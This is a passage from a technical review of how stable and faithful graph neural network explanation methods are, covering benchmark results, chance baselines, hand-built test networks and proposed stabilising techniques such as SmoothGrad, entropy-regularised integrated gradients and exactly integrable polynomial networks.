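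GNNExplainer's stability score of 0.96 is compatible with the chance-level results from the older benchmarks. Nerini and colleagues describe 0 as the score of completely random explanations, but a score of 0 requires the two vectors to point in opposite directions, which is impossible when all mask values are positive. Two unrelated masks with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, which gives a stability of 0.65. If the values are close together, the chance score is even higher. Two unrelated masks whose values average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.03 would score 0.96, even though their rankings are unrelated. GNNExplainer's mask values start near one half and often don't move far, so its high score may mostly reflect how similar they are to one another.

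Under the paper's guidelines, scores of at least 0.95 are suitable for regulatory reporting. An explainer could meet this threshold and still highlight a different set of edges on every run, so anyone who plans to show users a top-$k$ list should measure the stability of that list.

GraphMASK was the most stable method on both datasets in the table above but is the least stable here, probably because the two benchmarks ran it differently. It took 3 to 12 seconds per explanation in the newer benchmark, which suggests that the program trained new gates for each prediction, whereas the original method trains them once for a whole dataset. GraphMASK's earlier ranking is therefore not a reliable guide to versions that train from scratch each time. The newer benchmark doesn't replace the rest of the ranking in *GNNX-BENCH*, since it excludes PGExplainer and doesn't test RCExplainer.

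Retraining a model can change the results of even an explainer with no randomness. Sahoo and Mishra measured this in *GRAFT* (May 2026) on 13 datasets and four architectures. They trained each network five times with different starting weights and data splits. For each class, they chose ten varied example nodes, calculated integrated gradients for the node features, averaged the absolute scores and kept the top 20 features. They compared these lists across the five models. The comparison covers feature explanations for whole classes, not edge explanations or explanations of single predictions.

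| Dataset | Features | Chance | GCN | Graph attention network | GraphSAGE | Graph isomorphism network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1,433 | 0.007 | 0.902 | 0.291 | 0.334 | 0.206 |
| CiteSeer | 3,703 | 0.003 | 0.292 | 0.111 | 0.187 | 0.167 |
| Coauthor-Physics | 8,415 | 0.001 | 0.128 | 0.099 | 0.164 | 0.120 |
| Photo | 745 | 0.014 | 0.082 | 0.091 | 0.126 | 0.951 |
| Squirrel | 2,089 | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.199 | 0.239 | 1.000 |
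| Texas | 1,703 | 0.006 | 0.549 | 0.395 | 0.572 | 0.305 |

The average similarity over all 13 datasets and four architectures is 0.27, so two models share roughly eight of their 20 features. For the attention network on CiteSeer, the similarity is 0.11, or about four shared features. These values are low but far above chance, because two random lists of 20 from thousands of features would almost never overlap. The 0.11 is therefore stronger evidence of real agreement than 0.45 would be for ten edges on AIDS.

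Many words in a citation network carry overlapping information, so two equally accurate models may rely on different ones. Low similarity between their word lists therefore doesn't show that integrated gradients are unreliable. A list from one trained model describes that model and shouldn't be read as the words that define a subject.

The highest values in the table are suspect. The isomorphism network on Squirrel has a stability of 1.000, but when Sahoo and Mishra kept only its top 20 features, its accuracy averaged over classes was 0.200, the same as a model that always predicts one of the five classes. Photo shows the same pattern, with a stability of 0.951 and an accuracy of 0.134 on eight classes. Possibly most of the scores were tied at or near zero, and the program returned the same features each time because of their position in the array. The 0.902 for the GCN on Cora is uncertain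 for a different reason: a second table in the paper gives 1.000 for what appears to be the same setting.

These results also depend heavily on the choice of example nodes. The method always selects the same ten nodes for a given trained model, so repeated runs on that model agree perfectly. When Sahoo and Mishra instead drew the nodes at random five times for the same model, the similarity between lists was only 0.19 on Cora, 0.12 on CiteSeer and 0.43 on Wisconsin. The random choices also preserved slightly more accuracy than the method's own selection. The fixed selection rule hides this dependence on the examples, just as a fixed tie-breaking rule hides an arbitrary choice between equal edges.

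In *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (September 2026), Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta use variation between seeds to judge whether their new explainer is really better than an older one, SubgraphX. Their method searches for subgraphs that score well on a weighted mix of fidelity, familiar patterns and stability. Both explainers use a randomised tree search with 20 simulations per search. They repeat the search with several seeds on a fixed subset of each dataset and treat the spread of the results as a noise floor. On the molecules of MUTAG, the gain in fidelity exceeds this spread at every explanation size tested. On the synthetic BA-2Motif dataset it does so only for larger explanations, and on Proteins they call the advantage only suggestive.

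Reporting the spread this way is good practice, because a difference between two explainers means little if a new seed could reverse it. The paper's stability score is less useful for comparisons with other benchmarks. It sums the similarities between an explanation and the explanations of slightly altered graphs, weighting each similarity by how well the altered graph's explanation scores on fidelity and familiar patterns. As Verma and colleagues acknowledge, the score therefore combines stability with the other two goals. It can rise because the altered graphs' explanations have become more faithful, even if they are no more similar to the original explanation.

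### Average noise and worst-case changes

Most of these benchmarks average over random disturbances, which rarely include the most damaging edge changes. An explainer can therefore score as stable even if a few deliberately chosen edge changes would replace most of its explanation without changing the prediction.

For example, a molecule with 30 atoms and 31 bonds has 404 unbonded pairs of atoms, so there are 404 ways to add one edge. Suppose one of these additions replaces the entire explanation and the other 403 have no effect. The average Jaccard similarity is then 0.998, while the worst case is 0. A benchmark that tries 20 different random additions has a 5% chance of finding the damaging one. With two added edges there are more than 81,000 combinations, so random sampling is even less likely to find the worst one.

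The average is the right measure for accidental errors, such as missing citations or database mistakes, if the test noise resembles those errors. The worst case matters when someone has a reason to manipulate the explanation. For instance, a lender might want to hide that a model relies on a customer's connections, and could look for small changes to the graph that shift the explanation away from them. An explainer with a high average can still be vulnerable to such manipulation. For routine use, a single damaging change that would never arise by accident is a poor reason to reject an explainer.

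The lowest similarity in a random sample isn't a reliable estimate of the worst case. It tends to fall as the sample grows, so a benchmark with 1,000 random disturbances will usually have a lower minimum than one with 10. A deliberate search finds lower values, but it shows only that a bad change exists. Ruling out worse changes requires testing every permitted change or proving a bound, and the available bounds cover only some explainers under restrictive assumptions.

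### A test that separates the causes

A sound test first runs the explainer at least ten times with different seeds, keeping the trained model, graph and software fixed. For an explainer such as PGExplainer, this means retraining its scoring network each time, since otherwise the runs will match automatically. The similarity between these runs is the baseline for judging every later result.

After rerunning the explainer on the unchanged graph, one disturbs the graph and runs the explainer with the same starting values as before, then with new ones. Each original edge should keep its own starting value. Reusing the seed doesn't guarantee this, because an added edge can shift which random number goes to which edge. Suppose reruns on the unchanged graph have a similarity of 0.47. If disturbed graphs score 0.95 with matching starting values and 0.46 with new ones, the disturbance has little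 effect and the random start causes nearly all of the instability. If they score 0.50 with matching values, the disturbance has a large effect of its own.

The benchmark should compare explainers only on disturbed graphs for which the model still predicts the same class with a similar logit, and it should use the same graphs for every explainer. It should also report how many graphs this excludes, because the remaining ones are often those the model classifies most confidently. It also helps to count separately the edges that the disturbance added or deleted, since they can change the top-$k$ list even if the other edges' scores stay the same.

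Chance agreement is best measured on the same graphs, by drawing pairs of random lists with as many edges as the explanations for each graph and averaging the similarity of the pairs. Unlike a formula based on the average graph size, this accounts for uneven sizes. Graphs with at most $k$ edges should be left out because every explainer gets a perfect score on them.

An average similarity of 0.5 can mean that every explanation changes somewhat, or that half stay the same and half change completely. This difference matters to users, so the benchmark should show the spread across graphs. It should also report the spread across explainer seeds separately from the spread across retrained models, because only the first is purely a property of the explainer. Ten runs give 45 pairs, but the pairs share runs, so error margins shouldn't be calculated as if there were 45 independent measurements.

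For some graphs, the explanations will still be much less similar after the disturbance than between reruns, by far more than chance or the random start can explain. One can then delete each edge that entered or left the list, separately, in both the original and the disturbed graph. If the effects of these deletions changed along with the scores, the new scores probably reflect a real change in the model's computation. If only the scores changed, the explanation deserves less trust.

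## Whether stable scores are also correct

An explainer that always highlights the first ten edges in the array has an instability of zero, because its output is the same for every seed and on every machine. That output has nothing to do with the model. Stability measures only whether explanations agree with each other. Measuring faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model uses, requires running the model again or knowing the right answer in advance.

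Agarwal and colleagues run the model again. They remove everything that the explanation leaves out and measure how far the predicted probabilities move:

$$\text{unfaithfulness} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal K|}\sum_{u'\in\mathcal K}\big\lVert f(G_{u'}) - f(t(E_u, G_{u'}))\big\rVert_2$$

The set $\mathcal K$ contains node $u$ and slightly perturbed copies of it, $f$ gives the probabilities of all classes, and $t$ removes the features or edges that are not in the explanation $E_u$. The score is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ if all the probability moves from one class to another.

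The paper's bound on GraphMASK's instability depends on the weights of the scoring network. Its bound on unfaithfulness depends instead on the GNN's weights and on how much removing the unselected edges changes the neighbours' representations. A scoring network with tiny weights gives nearly constant scores and easily meets the instability bound, but this does not tighten the unfaithfulness bound.

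### Stable explanations that fail

On the citation network ogbn-arxiv, GraphMASK has the lowest instability (0.125) but the highest unfaithfulness (0.586) of the methods compared. An unfaithfulness of 0.586 is about the distance produced by moving 41% of the probability from one class to another.

GraphMASK could be both stable and unfaithful because it marks very few edges. Its masks then can't differ much, and the graph loses nearly all its edges when the model runs on the explanation. Two masks that each mark 6.25% of the edges and share none are exactly 0.125 apart, so the low instability doesn't prove that GraphMASK chose similar edges. The comparison of unfaithfulness is also uneven, because a feature explanation removes only some of the node's own features and leaves its neighbours intact, while an edge explanation cuts the node off from most of its neighbours. Still, the most stable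 method was clearly the worst at preserving the prediction.

The accuracy table in *NICE* contains a more extreme case. Luo and colleagues explained trained graph isomorphism networks on eight molecular datasets, kept the top 30% of edges and compared them with the annotated ones. On Alkane-Carbonyl, saliency has an F1 score of 0.00 with no spread across five seeds, while random selection scores 8.90. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of selected edges that are correct and the share of correct edges that are selected.)

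The table below gives two other measures, in percent. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct edge ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so random guessing would score 50.

| Method | Alkane-Carbonyl, correct edges found | Alkane-Carbonyl, AUC | Mutagenicity, correct edges found | Mutagenicity, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33.89 ± 4.29 | 52.05 ± 2.24 | 39.52 ± 1.33 | 55.47 ± 0.72 |
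| Saliency | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 34.32 ± 0.00 | 90.13 ± 0.12 | 84.86 ± 0.02 |
| GNNExplainer | 59.99 ± 4.20 | 67.22 ± 2.37 | 59.37 ± 3.67 | 66.84 ± 2.07 |
| PGExplainer | 94.69 ± 0.00 | 84.03 ± 0.00 | 91.52 ± 0.29 | 85.55 ± 0.17 |
| NICE | 97.64 ± 0.51 | 85.59 ± 0.27 | 93.92 ± 0.12 | 87.08 ± 0.11 |

Saliency's AUC of 34 on Alkane-Carbonyl is worse than guessing, which means it tends to rank the annotated edges below the others. On Mutagenicity, it is one of the better methods. Its scores barely vary between seeds on either dataset because saliency involves no random draws, so the spread can't be used to tell which result is good. GNNExplainer varies far more between seeds but does much better than saliency on Alkane-Carbonyl.

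GNNExplainer has the highest F1 on Alkane-Carbonyl, 32.16, against 27.31 for NICE. But NICE found 97.64% of the correct edges, so if every method kept 30% of the edges, no method could score above about 30. Unless GNNExplainer's score is a mistake, some methods must have kept a different share of the edges. AUC doesn't depend on how many edges are kept, so it is the safer comparison. NICE has the highest AUC on all eight datasets.

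### Networks built by hand

When an explainer misses the annotated edges, either the explainer is wrong or the model learned to use something else. The benchmark *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, October 2026) removes this ambiguity by setting the model's weights by hand. Each of its 14 GNNs detects one pattern of atoms and bonds, such as a nitrogen with two ethyl groups at the end of a particular chain.

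Each atom's features encode its element and its number of hydrogens, with a 1 in the right place and 0 everywhere else. The message from atom $i$ to atom $j$ is a product of three factors:

$$m_{ij} = \text{ReLU}(x_i^\top W_{\text{from}}) \odot \text{ReLU}(x_j^\top W_{\text{to}}) \odot \text{ReLU}(e_{ij}^\top W_e)$$

The factors depend on the sender, the receiver and the bond, and the message is zero unless all three match. For example, a layer can detect a nitrogen with single bonds to at least four carbons by having each such carbon send a 1. The nitrogen sums the messages, subtracts 3 and applies ReLU, which gives 1 for four carbons and 0 for three. Later layers combine these small features into larger ones, and the biggest network has seven layers.

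At the end, let $p_i$ be the product of atom $i$'s final features, which is positive only if all the required features are present at that atom. The networks come with two alternative output rules:

$$r_1 = \max_i p_i, \qquad r_2 = \text{ReLU}\Big(1 - \prod_i \text{ReLU}(1-p_i)\Big)$$

Both detect whether any atom completes the pattern, but $r_2$ is always 0 or 1 on real molecules. Matuszek and colleagues tested every network on molecules with its pattern and on more than five million without it, and found no errors. The correct explanation consists of all the atoms in every occurrence of the pattern, including required neighbours that can be any element.

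The table gives the mean AUC over the 14 networks for molecules that contain the pattern.

| Method | Output rule $r_1$ | Output rule $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |

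With $r_2$, saliency scores exactly 0.500 on every pattern. An atom that completes the pattern has $p_i = 1$, which puts $\text{ReLU}(1-p_i)$ at or just past its corner, where PyTorch uses a slope of 0. All the gradients are then zero, and so is every atom's score. This is a real case of the constant explainer from the start of the section, since the explanations agree perfectly between runs and contain no information. They would also pass the benchmark's test on molecules without the pattern, which requires only that no atom stands out.

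GNNExplainer also returned empty explanations for 13 of the 14 networks, probably because its masks start near one half. Four messages of 0.5 add up to 2, so a unit that subtracts 3 stays off, and the output and all the gradients are zero. PyTorch Geometric then sets the final scores to exactly 0. This would explain why none of the 50,000 combinations of settings tried on one molecule produced a correct explanation, since changing the learning rate has no effect when the gradient is zero.

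PGExplainer fails for a different reason. It scores an edge from the final representations of its two ends, and in these networks most atoms end with a representation of all zeros, whether or not they belong to the pattern, so all edges between two such atoms must get the same score. PGExplainer did well only on Pattern 12, which has three atoms. The network for that pattern checks a carbon for two features: one hydrogen and a double bond to oxygen, and one hydrogen and a single bond to another atom. Almost every carbon with the first feature also has the second, and PGExplainer learned to detect only the first. It therefore highlights formyl anions, which lack the second feature and don't contain the pattern.

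On another simple pattern, Matuszek and colleagues trained PGExplainer seven times with the best settings they had found, and only one run succeeded. If the other six collapsed to uniform scores, as PGExplainer did on that pattern in the main experiment, they agree perfectly with each other but not with the correct one, and a benchmark of stability across seeds would give a high score to the failed runs.

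### How an irrelevant atom gets credit

With $r_2$, integrated gradients rank all the pattern's atoms above all the others in every test molecule for 11 of the networks. The exceptions are Pattern 1 (39 errors in 7,660 molecules), Pattern 4 (173 in 1,137) and Pattern 5 (2 in 31).

In one molecule with Pattern 4, a nitrogen has four carbon neighbours. One of them, a methyl carbon outside the pattern, gets a higher score than two atoms in the pattern. Deleting the methyl carbon doesn't affect the prediction, so its score should be lower than theirs.

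The error arises on the path from the baseline to the real molecule. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, all the atom and bond features have the value $\alpha$ instead of 1. Each message is a product of three of them, so it equals $\alpha^3$, and the unit that detects four carbons has the value

$$\text{ReLU}(4\alpha^3 - 3).$$

This unit switches on at $\alpha \approx 0.91$. Increasing the methyl carbon's element feature by a tiny $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon\alpha^2$ inside the ReLU. The small increase then passes through the network in steps:

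1. It raises a second-layer feature at the nitrogen, which combines the four carbons with the two ethyl groups.
2. That feature raises a third-layer feature at a neighbouring carbon.
3. The third-layer feature raises a fourth-layer feature one atom further along the chain.
4. The fourth-layer feature raises the output.

All these units must be on at once while the output is still below its cap, which happens only near the end of the path. The methyl carbon's gradient becomes nonzero at $\alpha \approx 0.96$, peaks around 0.98 and returns to zero at the real molecule. Integrated gradients add up this spike and assign it to the carbon. The gradient jumps at a ReLU corner, as in the earlier examples, but here the corner is at an input that no real molecule has.

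The network outputs 1 whether the methyl carbon is fully present or absent, because it has separate units for a nitrogen with three carbons. When only the methyl carbon is partly weakened, the output drops to 0, because a partly present fourth carbon switches off the three-carbon units but is too weak to activate the four-carbon ones. An explainer that uses fractional masks could therefore easily and wrongly score this carbon as essential.

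The chain is longer in Pattern 5. A ring carbon outside the pattern strengthens a feature at its neighbour. The effect then passes through features at the next atom in three successive layers and at another atom in two more, and finally strengthens the output. In one of the two affected molecules, the ring carbon ranks above the nitrogen of an NH₂ group that belongs to the pattern.

Matuszek and colleagues used this mechanism to build a network designed to mislead integrated gradients. It detects Pattern 12 with six layers instead of one. Four of the layers only copy features forward, by multiplying each atom's features by signals from its neighbours. Every atom with a bond sends such a signal, so the copying changes nothing on real molecules. But on the path from the baseline, every neighbour affects the result. Integrated gradients were perfect in all 9,999 molecules for the original network,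 but in only 7.6% for the new one, where the mean AUC was 0.97.

The two networks make the same predictions on real molecules but respond differently to partly present atoms, so they are different functions, and the integrated gradients formula correctly gives them different scores. But the scores are a poor guide to which atoms the prediction needs, and rerunning the calculation would never reveal this because it returns the same scores each time.

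### Edges chosen by saliency against random edges

For trained models without a known answer, one can still test whether the highlighted edges matter more than others. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, a benchmark from May 2026, did this for eight kinds of graph model on eight node classification datasets. For each test node, they took all the edges within two steps and scored each edge by adding up the gradients at its two ends:

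$$S_{(u,v)} = \Big\lVert\frac{\partial\,\text{logit}}{\partial x_u}\Big\rVert + \Big\lVert\frac{\partial\,\text{logit}}{\partial x_v}\Big\rVert$$

They then masked the top 10% of the edges and recorded the drop in the predicted class's probability, $\text{Fid}^+$, which should be large. They also masked the other 90% and recorded the drop, $\text{Fid}^-$, which should be small. The overall score is the harmonic mean of $\text{Fid}^+$ and $1 - \text{Fid}^-$. They reported the difference between this score and the score of randomly chosen edges, multiplied by 100.

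Saliency beat random edges on average for every model and dataset, but its advantage varied widely. Averaged over the datasets, the advantage was 31.3 percentage points for GFT, a pretrained graph model, 27.2 for GraphSAGE and 24.3 for GIT, another pretrained model. For the other five models it was at most 14.0, the figure for GCNs. The largest advantage was for GFT on the web-page dataset WikiCS, where masking the top edges lowered the probability by 58 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for random edges.

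The smallest advantage was 0.2, for the graph attention network on the Tolokers dataset. There, masking the top edges lowered the probability by 0.1 points, and masking all the others lowered it by 0.0. This model hardly uses its edges, so no explainer could have found edges that matter. A low score in this test can therefore be due to the model rather than the explainer.

A high score isn't conclusive either. The formula measures the importance of nodes, so an edge can score high because it touches an important node, even if the edge carries nothing useful. The node under explanation often has a large gradient, which would raise the scores of all the edges attached to it. Most edges two steps away don't touch that node, so random selection mostly picks edges further out. Choosing the nearest edges might therefore beat random selection too. Random edges at the same distance would be a fairer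 comparison.

Guo and colleagues ran a similar test on molecules by removing the top 20% of atoms. For GCNs, the advantage over random atoms was 59.9 on the toxicity dataset Tox21 but only 2.6 on ChemHIV, although the method was the same and equally repeatable on both.

### When changed scores are right

Suppose a molecule contains two separate copies of a pattern that one of the hand-built networks detects. The correct explanation marks both. Replacing one atom then destroys the first copy. With $r_2$, the output is exactly 1 before and after, so the disturbance passes even a strict check on the logits. But the correct explanation now includes only the second copy, because the network reaches the same label from that copy alone. If each copy has five atoms, the Jaccard similarity between the two correct explanations is only 0.5. An explainer that kept marking both copies would appear perfectly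 stable even though half the atoms it marked after the replacement would be wrong.

In the intact molecule, either copy alone is enough for an output of 1, so two runs that return different copies can both be right, as with the interchangeable edges earlier. Matuszek and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficient explanation could be more compact, but they require both copies to be marked because removing just one doesn't change the prediction. This requirement lowers some of their scores. With $r_1$, the maximum passes gradients to only one copy, so saliency gets a lower score for omitting the other even if every atom it highlights is relevant.

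Such interchangeable evidence may explain why GNNExplainer's explanation quality stayed steady in *GNNX-BENCH* while the edges it selected changed between seeds. But quality is averaged over many graphs, so two runs can each preserve 80% of predictions while succeeding on different graphs.

For a single graph, a few extra runs of the model can show whether two different explanations are equally good. These runs use only the first explanation, only the second, only a random set of the same size, and the graph with both explanations deleted. If the model has two interchangeable sources of evidence, each explanation preserves the prediction, the random set doesn't, and deleting both explanations changes it. If the random set also preserves the prediction, the test can't show that either explanation is good. If deleting both doesn't change the prediction, the model has more evidence elsewhere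 or predicts that class by default.

### The limits of known answers

Annotated datasets have a known answer for the chemistry, but a trained model may not use it. This may be the case on Alkane-Carbonyl, where keeping only the annotated edges preserved the prediction hardly better than keeping random ones in the controlled comparison of masking and noise. If the model relies on something else, saliency could be faithful to it despite scoring zero. However, four of the explainers found more than 93% of the annotated edges from the model's responses, which would be unlikely if the model ignored those edges. Saliency is probably at fault, but the accuracy table isn't enough to confirm this. A more direct test would be to delete saliency's edges and the annotated ones in turn and compare the effects on the prediction.

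In a hand-built network, a wrong score must come from the explainer, and one can trace it through the weights to its cause. One such failure refutes the claim that a method always finds what the model uses. It doesn't show how often the method fails on trained networks, as Matuszek and colleagues stress, and they advise against using the benchmark to rank explainers. Their patterns contain no rings, and the features inside the networks are unusually clean. A perfect AUC shows only that the right atoms rank above the others, so a user may still not know where to set the cutoff.

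One of their experiments suggests the ranking depends heavily on the network's design. They built another network by hand from GINEConv, a standard message-passing layer, to detect molecules with both a fluorine atom and a carbonyl group. Integrated gradients had a mean AUC of 0.71 on this network, compared with 0.999 on the main networks. Saliency, which had tied for last place with $r_2$, came first with 0.79, but it produced a perfect explanation for only 3 of 9,999 molecules, and the other methods produced none. The network represents oxygen by a vector of zeros, the same as an absent atom, so integrated gradients gave the carbonyl's oxygen no credit. Saliency did give it credit, but only through the gradients for other elements.

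## Trials of methods meant to stabilise scores

Stable scores can still be wrong, so a trial of a stabilising method should check both whether the scores became steadier and whether they still describe the model. Most trials check only one. The methods also address different causes of instability. Softplus in place of ReLU removes jumps in the gradient, 64-bit arithmetic shrinks rounding errors, and noise of equal length limits how much masking shrinks messages, but none of these resolves a tie between two equally good edges.

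### Averaging gradients over noisy inputs

SmoothGrad, a common fix for gradients that jump, adds random noise to the input many times, calculates the gradient each time and averages the results. The average estimates the gradient of a smoothed model that has no corners. At each point, the smoothed model's output is the original model's average output over noisy inputs around that point.

Take the earlier example, $f = 10\cdot\text{ReLU}(\omega_a x_a - \omega_b x_b)$ with $x_b = 0.99$, and add independent Gaussian noise to the two edge weights. With unlimited draws, the score of edge $a$ would be:

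| Standard deviation of the noise | Score at $x_a = 1.00$ | Score at $x_a = 0.98$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7.6 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 4.6 |

More noise makes the score steadier but harder to interpret. The score of 5.3 is an average over noisy copies. The unit is active in about half of them, where the gradient is 10, and inactive in the rest, where it is 0, so 5.3 isn't the gradient of the original model at any point. Deleting the edge would still lower the output by only 0.1.

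Averaging also introduces random error. With 50 draws, the error in the 5.3 is about 0.7, as large as the remaining difference between 5.3 and 4.6. Reducing it to 0.07 would take 5,000 draws, each with a forward and a backward pass. Choosing the noise is also difficult on graphs, because adding noise to edge weights produces values such as 0.93, which don't occur in an unweighted graph. Deleting random edges would keep the inputs realistic, but losing an edge is a drastic change for a node with only two.

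The best measurements in the sources here come from image classifiers. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* compares integrated gradients with and without noise averaging, using 200 model evaluations for each. The version without averaging takes 200 steps along one path, and the version with averaging takes 20 steps for each of ten noisy copies of the input. The table shows the largest change in the scores over 50 small random disturbances, first as a plain distance and then as the relative change in the scores divided by the relative change in the input.

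| Network | Distance, no averaging | Distance, averaging | Relative change, no averaging | Relative change, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.687 | 0.280 | 30.3 | 141.1 |
| EfficientNet | 0.346 | 0.218 | 18.8 | 22.6 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.902 | 0.414 | 23.1 | 25.6 |
| ViT-Base | 0.468 | 0.266 | 20.6 | 17.9 |
| EVA-02 | 0.656 | 0.218 | 134.2 | 21.3 |
| DeiT3 | 0.641 | 0.181 | 42.1 | 30.5 |

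The distance falls for all six networks, but the relative change rises for three of them. Averaging cancels gradients of opposite sign, which shrinks the scores as well as their fluctuations, so part of the apparent gain in stability is a change of scale.

SmoothGrad on its own, with 50 noisy copies, also did worse than integrated gradients on all three fidelity measures for all six networks. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because SmoothGrad averages plain gradients, while the other method integrates gradients along a path.

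### Entropy-regularised integrated gradients

The same paper proposes a different way to limit the influence of irregular gradients. Integrated gradients use the gradient itself to decide how much credit each input gets, so a spike in the gradient becomes a spike in the score. The new method moves along the same path and records how much the output changes at each step, $\delta f$. It then divides that change among the inputs with weights that sum to 1:

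$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}, \qquad s_i = \sum_{\text{steps}} w_i\,\delta f$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for input $i$ and $\tau$ is a temperature. These weights are the most even ones possible (those with the highest entropy) for a given average squared gradient.

Suppose three inputs have gradients of 3, 1 and 0. Their weights are 0.89, 0.06 and 0.04 at $\tau = 3$, and 0.40, 0.31 and 0.30 at $\tau = 30$. As $\tau$ grows further, each weight approaches one third whatever the model does, so the scores are stable but don't help explain the model. Even at $\tau = 3$, an input that never affects the output gets some credit.

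In the ReLU example, the method removes the jump. At $x_a = 1.00$, the output rises by 0.1 along the path and the weights at $\tau = 3$ are 0.66 and 0.34, so the scores are 0.066 for edge $a$ and 0.034 for edge $b$. At $x_a = 0.98$ the output stays at 0 along the whole path, and so do both scores. But edge $b$ *lowers* the output by 9.9 at $x_a = 1.00$, and its score of 0.034 is positive. Squaring the gradients discards their signs, so the basic method can't separate edges that support a prediction from edges that oppose it. (An appendix to the paper discusses a signed version.)

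The paper's Theorem 2 bounds how far the scores move when the input changes by a small vector $\eta$:

$$\lVert\Delta s\rVert \le \Big(L_f + \tfrac12 L_g|\Gamma|\Big)\lVert\eta\rVert\,\big(1 + R(\tau)\big), \qquad R(\tau) \approx \frac{L_f^2 L_g|\Gamma|}{2\tau\,(L_f + \frac12 L_g|\Gamma|)}$$

$L_f$ and $L_g$ are the Lipschitz constants of the model and of its gradient, and $|\Gamma|$ is the length of the path. The first factor accounts for the change in the model's response, and $R(\tau)$ accounts for the change in the weights. For example, if $L_f = 2$, $L_g = 1$ and $|\Gamma| = 4$, the bound is $4\,(1 + 2/\tau)$ times the size of the disturbance. The multiplier is 6.7 at $\tau = 3$ and 4.3 at $\tau = 30$, and it stays above 4 at every temperature. In practice one can't use the theorem to choose $\tau$, because the Lipschitz constants of deep networks are generally intractable to compute.

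The authors instead tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1,000. Fidelity and the overlap between high scores and the object in the picture were best at intermediate values. The scores were much less stable below about 3, while above it stability levelled off and the scores became less informative. They recommend $\tau = 3$, but the effect of this value depends on the scale of the model's output. Multiplying the output by ten multiplies the squared gradients by 100, so a temperature of 3 then has the same effect as 0.03 did before.

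On the six ImageNet networks, the largest distance between scores was roughly 1,600 to 16,000 times smaller with the new method than with plain integrated gradients. The relative measure improved by a factor of only 4 to 84. A likely reason for the difference is that a fixed total is spread over about 150,000 pixel values, so the scores and the distances between them are tiny. On a second dataset, of pet photographs, the new method had the worst relative stability of the six methods for one of the five networks.

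None of these stability measures compares the rankings that determine a top-$k$ list. The fidelity measures do depend on the ranking, and on those the method beat the strongest alternative by only 0.44% on average. The method takes about 25% more time per step than integrated gradients.

The paper tests only image models, so it is unclear whether the method helps on graphs. A molecule with 31 edges is very different from an image with 150,000 inputs, and a user would at least have to choose the temperature again.

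### Networks that allow exact integration

Integrated gradients have a separate numerical error that comes from replacing the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, remove it by changing the GNN. (Aumann–Shapley attribution along a straight path is the quantity that integrated gradients approximate.) Their network, published in July 2026, replaces ReLU with

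$$\sigma(z) = z + \theta z^2$$

where training sets $\theta$. It also replaces normalisation with a learned scaling. Everything else in a block is linear, so the logit is a polynomial in the node features. Each block can at most double its degree, which gives a degree of at most $2^L$ after $L$ blocks and at most $2^L - 1$ for the gradient.

Gauss–Legendre quadrature uses $m$ points to integrate any polynomial of degree up to $2m-1$ exactly. With two blocks, the gradient along the path has degree at most 3, so two points are enough, at 0.211 and 0.789 of the way along the path. For $t^3$, averaging the values at these points gives the exact integral, 0.25, while averaging the values at the midpoints of two equal steps gives 0.219.

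Feng and colleagues compared the sum of the scores with the change in the logit for a network with four blocks. As predicted, the error fell to the level of 32-bit rounding at eight points. The number of points needed doubles with each additional block, so a network with eight blocks would need 128.

The polynomial network was less accurate than an ordinary GIN on four of five datasets, by less than one percentage point each time, and slightly more accurate on the fifth. It sometimes needed much longer training, such as 800 epochs instead of 100 on Mutagenicity. The guarantee doesn't apply to ReLU, batch normalisation, attention or softmax probabilities, so the method can't repair explanations of an existing ordinary GNN.

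Exact integration removes only numerical integration error. The scores still depend on the baseline and the path, and a smooth polynomial can have a gradient that changes quickly. Feng and colleagues measured completeness and fidelity but didn't test whether the explanations became more stable when the graph changed. They report higher fidelity than integrated gradients with 50 points. Since 50 points usually leave little integration error, the different network or another part of the set-up probably contributed to the difference.

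Their scores are for features and nodes. The same reasoning would extend to edge weights if every block passed messages, because each block would then add 1 to the degree and double the result. After four blocks, the logit would have degree 30 in the edge weights, and 15 points would be enough.

### Dividing the output without gradients or training

*GOAt* (Lu, Mills and colleagues, 2024) avoids both random starts and numerical integration. It expands a GNN's output into a sum of products and divides each product equally among its factors. If three edges appear in a product worth 10, each gets 10/3. An edge's score is the sum of its shares, and the scores add up to the difference between the outputs with and without the inputs.

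The method represents each ReLU unit by the ratio of its output to its input, which is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it isn't. It treats this ratio as another factor, then passes the ratio's share of the credit on to the edges that feed the unit.

In the two-neighbour example at $x_a = 1.00$, the products are 10 and −9.9. Edge $a$ gets half of the first product and edge $b$ gets half of the second. The other halves go to the ratio and add up to 0.05, which the edges split equally. The final scores are 5.025 and −4.925, which correctly add up to 0.1. At $x_a = 0.98$, the ratio and both scores are 0. The method gives the same scores on every run, but they still jump at the ReLU's corner.

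The paper also reports stability, which it defines as the share of a dataset's graphs that the $k$ most common explanations cover, rather than as agreement between two explanations of one prediction. An explainer could get a perfect score by highlighting the same irrelevant pattern in every molecule.

### Matching the model's internal representations

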